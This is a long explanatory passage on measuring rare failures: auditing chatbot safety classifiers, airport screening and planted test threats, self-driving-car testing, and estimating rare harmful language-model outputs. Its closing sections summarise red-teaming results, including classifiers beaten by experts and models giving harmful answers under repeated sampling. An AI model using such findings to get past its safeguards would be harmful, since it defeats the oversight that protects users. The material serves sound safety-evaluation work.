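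Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy … at risk* raises the related objection that unclear duties and large penalties will push AI companies to deal with the police in whatever way keeps them out of trouble. The worry is reasonable, because if a company is fined for failing to report a dangerous conversation but pays nothing for a needless referral, its cheapest policy is to report almost everything.

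The harm from a looser referral rule depends on numbers nobody has published. If the rule led to 1,000 referrals for every real attacker, 999 people would have to explain their private conversations to a police officer. Someone who considers a missed massacre 10,000 times as bad as one such interview should accept that tradeoff. But police also have limited time, and after hundreds of empty referrals, officers too could start to take them less seriously, which is the cry-wolf effect.

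### Misses in traffic that nobody reviews

OpenAI could at least reconsider the first account because its staff had read the chats. Conversations that no classifier flagged are much harder to learn about.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million messages, 100 of them dangerous, and the classifiers flag 10,000, including 80 of the dangerous ones. Reviewers who read every flagged message will learn that precision is 0.8%, but not that recall is 80%, because recall also depends on the other 20 dangerous messages, which nobody has read. Reviewers will also see so few real cases that they may start to expect none, a problem that airports have studied in their X-ray screeners.

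Reading a random sample of the unflagged messages would rarely uncover a miss. The 20 misses are spread among 9,990,000 unflagged messages, or about 1 in 500,000. A sample of 10,000 messages would contain 0.02 misses on average, so about 98 out of 100 such audits would find none.

An audit that found nothing would also prove very little. If the classifiers had missed 200 dangerous messages instead of 20, recall would be only 29%, yet the audit would still find none of them about 82% of the time. To expect to find one of the 20 misses, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 private messages, nearly all from people who had done nothing to attract attention.

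Reviewers' mistakes make the estimate worse. If they wrongly mark one harmless message in 1,000 as dangerous, the audit of 10,000 will produce about ten false finds and almost certainly no real ones. Scaling those finds up to all the unflagged traffic would give an estimate of 10,000 misses. Every find therefore needs a careful second review before anyone uses it to estimate the total.

### Sampling by score

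A better audit uses *stratified sampling*, based on the scores the classifier has already assigned. The auditor divides the unflagged messages into bands by score and samples more heavily just below the threshold, where most misses probably are. To correct for the uneven sampling, the auditor weights each miss found by the number of messages in its band divided by the number reviewed in that band.

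Here is one way to spend the same 10,000 reviews. The auditor doesn't know the numbers in the third column.

| Score | Unflagged messages | Misses | Reviewed | Expected finds | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 15 | 6,000 | 1.0 | 15 |
| Lower | 900,000 | 4 | 3,000 | 0.013 | 300 |
| Very low | 9,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9,000 |

The auditor can now expect to find about one miss instead of 0.02. To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor adds up the weights of the ones found. Over many audits, this estimate would average 20, the true number. Without the weights, the auditor would greatly overstate how common misses are, because the sample comes mostly from the riskiest band.

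A single audit's estimate is still very uncertain. Most likely, the audit will find either nothing, giving an estimate of 0, or one case in the top band, giving an estimate of 15. Very occasionally, it will find a case in the bottom band, which adds 9,000 to the estimate. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically is from the truth, is about 100, a modest improvement on the random audit's 140 or so. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the bottom band.

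The audit is much more useful for choosing a threshold. If the company estimates from repeated audits that the top band contains about 15 misses, it can expect flagging the whole band to raise recall from 80% to about 95% and require ten times as many reviews. It can then decide whether catching 15 more cases justifies 90,000 more reviews.

This audit is unlikely to catch dangerous messages that the classifier confidently scored as harmless, because they fall in the bottom band, where the audit covers very few messages. Distributing the reviews differently would help somewhat, but no distribution of 10,000 reviews can reliably find one message in 9 million. Finding it requires a source of information other than the classifier's score.

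### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called *capture–recapture*, can also use two detectors in place of the two catches.

Suppose detector A finds 80 dangerous messages and a separate detector B finds 50, with reviewers confirming each one, and 40 messages appear in both sets. A has therefore caught 40 of B's 50, or 80%. If B's finds are a fair sample of all the dangerous messages as far as A is concerned, A's recall is about 80%, and the total is about 80 / 0.8 = 100. In general,

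estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Together, the two detectors have found 90 different messages, so about ten are still missing. This estimate doesn't require anyone to read a random sample of unflagged messages.

The estimate assumes *independence*, which means that B is equally likely to catch a message whether or not A caught it. This assumption is often false because some dangerous messages are so blunt that any detector will catch them, while others are so vague that most will miss them. Companies may also train both detectors on the same examples, which gives the detectors the same gaps.

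Suppose there are still 100 dangerous messages and the detectors still find 80 and 50, but now 48 appear in both sets. The formula gives a total of about 83, so A's recall seems to be 96% and only about one message seems to have escaped both detectors, when in fact 18 have. Capture–recapture overestimates recall when detectors share a blind spot, and the larger the blind spot, the larger the overestimate. It underestimates recall when the detectors specialise in different dangers.

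The second detector should therefore work as differently as possible from the first. If A classifies single messages, B could analyse behaviour across a whole account, or the second source could be reports from worried relatives or police files. The second Tumbler Ridge account came to light this way, after OpenAI received the shooter's name from outside its own systems. One case is not enough for an estimate, but a company could routinely search its accounts for attackers named in published reports and count how many of the relevant conversations its classifiers had flagged. This check would cover only people who went on to attack and whom the company could match to an account.

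Companies can also plant test conversations in the traffic, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage X-rays. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of danger that someone has thought to write tests for.

### Anthropic's paused releases

A company can also hold back a new model until its filters are good enough. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic CEO reveals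 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, meant to gain time for security and alignment work.

The pause follows from the rule for acting. Missing a dangerous conversation can do more harm when the model is more capable, so the filter should act on weaker evidence. With the same classifier, that means refusing more innocent users, and building a better classifier takes time. The quoted passage doesn't include the standard or the results, so it is unclear whether the classifiers were missing too much or blocking too much.

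Before release, a new model has no live traffic to audit, so its developer has to rely on attacks by testers and experience with older models. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of such attacks on their final system. No attack got answers to all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts working outside the paid testing programme had beaten the earlier two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. These results are good evidence of how well the system handles skilled people trying to extract weapons information, but almost no evidence of how well it would handle a user like the one in Tumbler Ridge, whose chats were alarming because of what they suggested about her, not because of anything the chatbot told her.

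## Airport X-ray screening and planted test threats

OpenAI and Facebook rely on people to judge what their software has flagged, much as Ford and Uber relied on people to step in when their software failed. But people who rarely meet a danger also learn not to expect it. As a result, searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Much of the research uses tasks modelled on airport X-ray screening, where officers look at bags all day and hardly ever see a real bomb.

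### How rarity raises the miss rate

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this fourfold increase and notes that trained radiologists and US airport security officers are also affected.

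*The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) examined much rarer targets, using millions of searches from the smartphone game Airport Scanner. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so it fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. Trained officers may do better, because the players had little at stake and hardly any practice with the rarest items.

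An average can hide poor detection of ultra-rare items, as it did with the untreated collapsed lungs. If 5% of threats were ultra-rare items, a screener with the players' detection rates would still find 89% of threats overall. Detection seems to depend on how often each kind of target appears, even if searchers often find other kinds.

Professionals show the effect too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained US officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rays. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

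The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the base rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough to leave the prevalence almost unchanged. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases together, so that half the women had cancer, they missed 12%. Most of the difference probably came from the setting, though radiologists who know they are in a study may also try harder.

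### Stricter searchers and less able ones

Searchers may miss more targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, or because they have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes.

Suppose a screener's impression of each bag's danger can be scored as a number. The average score is 0 for harmless bags and 2 for bags with a threat, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group. The gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is the screener's *sensitivity*, written d′. The *criterion* is the screener's threshold for reporting a threat.

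| Screener | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Threats missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Stricter | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Less sensitive | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

The stricter screener and the less sensitive one both miss half the threats, but their false-alarm rates differ. Researchers use this difference to calculate sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

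The hit rate is the same as recall, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the stricter screener, the formula gives 0 − (−2) = 2, so sensitivity is unchanged. For the less sensitive screener, it gives 0 − (−1) = 1. New instructions or incentives might be enough to help the stricter screener, while the less sensitive one needs clearer images, more training or a rest.

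Most experiments find that searchers are less willing to report a target when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, hits and false alarms both fall, and searchers look at fewer objects and answer "no target" sooner. Haste does not fully explain this change. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a summary of an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. The volunteers raised more false alarms but did not rush their "target" answers.

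Becoming stricter about calling something a threat is partly rational. At 1% prevalence, a screener with a d′ of 2 who thought a miss no worse than a false alarm should raise the criterion to 3.3, by the rule for acting, and would then miss about 90% of threats. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the criterion should go back to 1. Searchers who miss a larger share of targets as targets get rarer are therefore right to adjust to the base rate, but they give too little weight to the harm of a miss.

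Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, used instructions to change how readily 31 security officers reported a threat. When the officers reported threats more readily, their d′ fell, although a pure measure of sensitivity should have stayed the same. By the same logic, d′ may rise when the rarity of threats makes officers report them less readily, which could hide a real loss of sensitivity.

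Mind wandering may also explain many of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of their analyses. It can't account for the whole effect, because it slowed people's "no target" answers, whereas rarity made them faster.

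### Remedies

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only adding bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

Later attempts to close the gap in detection between rare and common targets have mostly failed as well, according to a review in Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at made no difference. Filming them improved detection in general, but the gap remained. Studies of adding a second reader have had conflicting results.

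*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports a large reduction in the low-prevalence effect when people were asked to pick the object most like a target in every image. An airport that did this would have to follow up on an object in every bag. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen object was a target, the effect returned.

In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, but how often a target appeared still affected performance more than reward did.

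Becker and colleagues tested whether mixing known targets into a search task would improve detection as much as a burst of practice. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, improved detection in the ordinary displays about as much as a burst did, with no significant change in false alarms. But the added displays also raised the overall share with a target from 10% to 25%, a large increase for an airport to match.

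In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. An eye-tracking experiment may explain why: planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them look at more objects in total. Planting targets also worked without feedback, probably because it made the planted target seem more common.

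### Threat image projection

Many airports already use *threat image projection* (TIP), which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require it. Each picture is a *seeded positive*, a known dangerous example planted among the normal images to test whether the system catches it.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how a common type of system works. The software has a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats. When it selects a bag for a test, it picks a threat from the library and a position and angle for it. It then merges the threat image with the bag's X-ray image, adjusting the threat's colour and brightness for its material and for whatever overlaps it, and sharpens both in the same way.

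The screener sees a single picture and decides whether it contains a threat. If the screener reports a planted threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. The system records the screener's responses and calculates a hit rate, the share of planted threats that the screener reported.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for airport checkpoints in the United States. Its managers check these hit rates every month and send screeners below a target percentage for retraining, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The target is secret. At many airports that follow EU rules, screeners who fall short must also pass an image test before they return to work.

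Combining the records from different airports could show which threats screeners tend to miss. But HSToday quotes GAO's finding that the TSA's data were incomplete for every year from 2009 to 2014, because software was incompatible and data weren't uploaded automatically. The TSA agreed to collect complete results and analyse them nationally.

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate the realism of 600 planted images from its machines. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the software had placed the threat so that it seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag, so projecting more threats into bags would be an easy improvement.

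Screeners at that airport reported 88% of planted threats. This probably overstates how many real threats they would find, since planted images can look odd, which makes them easier to spot. The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on planted threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

There is only weak evidence that threat image projection (TIP) helps screeners catch real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said the system made the work more engaging. But real bombs are too rare to compare detection rates for them, so the improvement must have been measured in some kind of test. TIP performance data are also secret, so outsiders can't check whether airports use good settings.

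### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, someone poses as a passenger and tries to carry a weapon or an imitation bomb through a checkpoint. The TSA told GAO that one of its programmes uses local role players to run about 6,500 such tests a year. The results are secret. Officers who fail must retrain before they return to the duty they were tested on.

The best-known results came from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported that testers had got through in 95% of trials. Officials confirmed to CNN that the figure was 67 of 70 tests (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015).

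GAO explains that the testers in the study behind the 95% figure hid inoperable handguns and simulated explosives on their bodies, so the items never went through the baggage X-ray. Researchers sometimes mistake the figure for the miss rate of baggage screeners, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* does. It does not contradict the European screeners' 88% hit rate or measure the low-prevalence effect.

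In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Inspector General Roth (2015) told the Senate that auditors without special training had run the tests at eight airports with consistent results, and that technology, procedures and people had all failed. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the TSA was not surprised, because its own tests had shown similar results.

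An official statement quoted in Techdirt's *TSA* said the tests covered "only a discrete segment" of the agency's capabilities. Roth said the tests examined the checkpoint as a whole. Both statements can be true because aviation security also includes intelligence work and other measures away from the checkpoint.

Roth also described tests of checked baggage screening. In 2014 his office found significant weaknesses caused by both people and equipment, and no improvement since 2009 despite more than $550 million of investment. The TSA had no process for finding out why its equipment failed a test.

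Official reports since then have not settled whether checkpoints improved. In 2017 a source familiar with a newer secret report told ABC News that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark" (Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*). In June 2019 the DHS Office of Inspector General again testified to Congress about its covert testing (*Testimony of Deputy Assistant*, 2019). The detailed results are secret and the methods may have differed between rounds, so a drop in the failure rate from 95% to about 80% is weak evidence of progress.

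### What each kind of test can measure

TIP produces far more data than covert tests, which are much rarer. At the European airport, each threat in the library appeared about 376 times a year on average, enough to show which images screeners tend to miss. But TIP tests only whether an officer notices a threat on the screen, not whether the X-ray machine would show a real bomb or whether the officer who opened the bag would find it. A covert test covers those steps too, but a single failure may not show which step went wrong.

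Neither method can measure recall for threats that nobody has thought of, and the same is true of planted chatbot conversations. Roth cites a 2006 plot to use liquid explosives on transatlantic flights and bombs hidden in printer cartridges in 2010 as cases that intelligence foiled and screening could not detect. Officers tested with a library of guns, knives and conventional bombs could have had excellent hit rates until the day of such an attack. Becker and colleagues' experiment with two letters also suggests that officers who practise on planted threats may get no better at finding anything else.

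*Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes teaching novices to recognise 14 kinds of safe item instead of threats, so that they could search a simulated bag for anything that did not belong. This method does not depend on a list of threats, but a bomb inside a working laptop might still look like a safe item.

Planting threats also changes how often screeners see a bomb. Suppose one bag in a million contains a real bomb and the software adds a fictional one to one bag in 100. Of the bombs on the screen, 9,999 in 10,000 are then fictional, so screeners' expectations depend almost entirely on the software. That is useful if real bombs look like the planted ones. But the hit rate is measured while screeners see a bomb in about one bag in 100, so it is little help in predicting how they would do if the airport switched the software off. Evans and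 colleagues avoided this problem by planting cases slowly, which is a better way to measure the hit rate under normal conditions but doesn't raise it.

### People who check an AI system's work

Someone who checks the output of a good AI system is also searching for something rare, its mistakes. Suppose four of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and an AI system flags 50 of the 1,000, including on average 90% of those with cancer. About 7% of the flagged women have cancer, many times the usual rate, compared with only about one in 2,400 of the women it clears.

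The low-prevalence effect should therefore make radiologists better at finding cancer in the flagged group and worse in the cleared group. If a radiologist who checked the cleared mammograms missed 30% of the remaining cancers, as in Evans and colleagues' hospital, the AI and the radiologist together would miss 3% of all cancers at this stage. But cancers in the cleared group are about ten times rarer than usual, and probably harder to see. If the radiologist missed 70% of them, the two together would miss 7%, not much better than the 10% the AI would miss alone.

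A better AI system makes the human check harder. If the AI caught 99% of cancers, only about one in 24,000 women it cleared would have cancer, and a radiologist could read cleared mammograms for months without finding one. The AI and the radiologist together would still miss fewer cancers than before, because the AI had improved, but the radiologist might be contributing almost nothing. The same applies to a person who checks AI-written code or reads conversations that a chatbot's classifiers have passed as harmless.

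A hospital could measure the radiologist's contribution by planting mammograms with known cancers among those the AI had cleared. The planted cancers would have to be ones the AI had actually missed, since obvious ones would make the radiologist look better than they are. Planting is less promising as a way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

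## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to observe

Carmakers can't plant fatal crashes in real traffic the way an airport can plant a fictional bomb in every hundredth bag. Until a new self-driving car kills someone, the most direct evidence of its safety is the distance it has driven without a death. Statisticians can calculate how strong this evidence is, and it is weak when failures are very rare.

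### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. If a given value of p makes that chance less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so testers can reject that value with 95% confidence. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

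p ≈ 3 / n

By the *rule of three*, a chatbot that gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 test conversations could still have a true rate of dangerous answers as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million similar conversations a day would produce 300 of them.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (2.996 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

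That is the best case. The table adds harder and easier goals, all at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock give the 275 million and 8.8 billion mile figures, and the others follow from their formulas.

| What the test should show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Injury rate no higher than human drivers', with no injuries in testing | 3.9 million |
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', with no deaths in testing | 275 million |
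| The same, with one death in testing | 435 million |
| Death rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 5 billion |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion |

The last goal takes so long because testers would have to wait for about 96 deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it could be impossible to measure safety accurately until large numbers of self-driving cars are already on the road.

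Even with no deaths, Waymo's 270 million driverless miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to pass the test. Waymo's evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo updates its software often, and strictly speaking every update restarts the count, although a small fix probably leaves most of the earlier evidence valid.

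### Importance sampling

Testers can avoid most of these miles if they know which situations are dangerous. In *importance sampling*, they run dangerous situations far more often than these occur in real life, then give each result less weight to compensate. Write p(x) for the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) for its probability in the test. Then

failure rate = average over all tests of [failure(x) × p(x) / q(x)]

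where failure(x) is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not. The audit that sampled unflagged chatbot messages by score relied on the same kind of weighting.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 simulated drives.

| Situation | Share of real drives | Share of tests | Weight (p/q) | Tests | Failures | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 99.989% | 50% | 2 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
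| A car cuts in sharply | 0.01% | 25% | 0.0004 | 2,500 | 50 | 0.02 |
| A car cuts in and brakes | 0.001% | 25% | 0.00004 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.02 |

The weighted failures add up to 0.04. Dividing by 10,000 tests gives a failure rate of 4 per million drives. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5.5%, which is far too high.

If the testers had simulated 10,000 typical drives instead, they would have expected 0.04 failures and probably found none. They would have needed about 46 million typical drives to match the weighted estimate's standard error of about 7%.

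However, a single failure with a large weight can ruin the estimate. If the car had failed on one of the drives in ordinary traffic, that failure would have counted as 2, and the estimate would have jumped from 4 to about 204 per million. Importance sampling therefore works well only if the testers already have a good idea of where the failures are.

### Simulated traffic that learns to cause crashes

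Real traffic has too many possible situations to list in a table. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to find the dangerous ones.

The researchers used recordings of ordinary driving to estimate how likely a human driver is to make each manoeuvre in a given situation. Every tenth of a second, each simulated car can choose one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking, or change lanes to the left or right. All the cars except the one most threatening to the test vehicle choose with the same probabilities as human drivers. For that car, a neural network sets the probability of a hostile move, such as cutting in. The program records each manoeuvre's probability in normal driving, p, and its probability in the simulation, q, then multiplies all the ratios p/q to get the weight for the whole drive.

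The team trained the network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. The reward was highest when the crash estimates varied least. Most moments on the road are uneventful, and the network can learn nothing about crashes from them, so the team removed them from the training data. In a preliminary experiment, where the only aim was to make the test vehicle crash, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

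In the basic simulation, a car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed on about one drive in 6 million in ordinary traffic and one in 310 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates and the mixes of crash types in the two kinds of traffic agreed to within the precision of the experiment. The table shows how many drives it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
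|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

For the track tests, the team used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car was alone on the track, but its software responded to virtual cars as if they were there. This let the team provoke crashes with the virtual cars without any physical damage.

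The simulation results are more convincing than the track results because the team ran 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and could check the weighted estimate against them. Nobody could drive a real car around a track 25 million times, so the track figure for ordinary traffic must have been calculated rather than measured. The track tests do show that the method can run with a real vehicle.

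In one version of the method, the team trained the network on drives that the network itself had generated. The network caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. A program can learn to produce the easiest kinds of crash repeatedly while neglecting others that matter just as much. The team noticed the error because it had the correct rate for comparison, which a company testing a new car would not have.

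### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that rare dangers make a self-driving system hard to train as well as hard to test.

A neural network learns by using batches of examples to estimate how to adjust itself. If only one example in a million involves danger, noise from the rest hides the useful information. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an estimate from all the data then has at least a million times the variance of one from only the dangerous examples. They add that existing corrections for class imbalance usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, but the ratios in driving often exceed a million to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

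Importance sampling also becomes less reliable in complicated scenes, because the weight of a drive is a product of many ratios. If a crash takes 20 manoeuvres and each is half as likely in the test as in real traffic, its weight is 2^20, or about a million. The test will hardly ever produce that crash, and when it does, that one drive will dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues limit this problem by changing the behaviour of one car at a few critical moments, so that most of the ratios stay close to 1.

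### Rare outputs of language models

A language model gives a score to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a particular token gets the highest score when the input is random.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three very small models and eight kinds of input, such as random Spanish tokens or random fragments of computer code. It approximated the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. It then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always return zero.

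Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that raised the target token's score. A third, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include even a one-in-a-billion output, so QLD does not need to find any input that produces the token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

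Importance sampling outperformed QLD, and both outperformed ordinary sampling. But importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined for such estimates, so they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real safety test.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and importance sampling no longer came out ahead. They also introduced a method that breaks a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. For example, if six rounds each keep one state in ten, the estimated probability is one in a million.

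When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and about as well as QLD on the third. QLD did better when underestimates counted more, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is usually the safer error in a safety audit, though it can waste effort on failures that will hardly ever happen. Parulekar and Liu regard their estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, not as a guarantee. Even the "true" values are uncertain for the rarest outputs, because 4.3 billion inputs produce a one-in-a-billion output only about four times.

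Another approach avoids sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates how statistics such as the mean and variance change as data pass through a neural network. For events too rare to appear in the sample, this was more accurate than any of the sampling methods, and ordinary sampling did worse than always answering zero. But the networks had random weights, and it is unclear how well the calculation would work on a trained language model.

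### Forecasting from a smaller set of questions

A company about to release a chatbot may have a thousand test questions and expect millions from users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from Anthropic tried to predict the chatbot's worst responses to those users' questions.

Researchers measured the probability that each question would produce a harmful output, instead of checking a single answer. A question the model refuses every time in testing may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, so measuring these probabilities can reveal risk even when every answer in the test is safe.

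The forecast relies on *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the harmful-output probability that only one question in n exceeds. The team found that −log₁₀ Q(n) tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q is 10⁻⁸ for 100 questions and 10⁻⁶ for 1,000. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold increase should bring it to 4.5, and the next to about 3.4. The worst of 100,000 questions would then produce a harmful output about once in 2,400 attempts, compared with once in a million for the worst of the first 1,000.

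Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their extreme-value method fitted a trend to the ten highest probabilities in samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Its average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Forecasts from larger samples were more accurate. When samples of 900 questions were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

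That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to tell whether a risk is just above or just below a limit. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, the team correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

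Estimating the probability of failure for complete answers requires many answers to each question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They first gave five models 313 harmful requests to show how many failures can be missed by testing one answer per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

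An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, so some of the increase may be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer because of these errors alone. But when the same judge checked another model, Olmo-3-7B, it found a harmful answer for only 18% of requests, so its false-alarm rate was probably much lower than one in 10,000.

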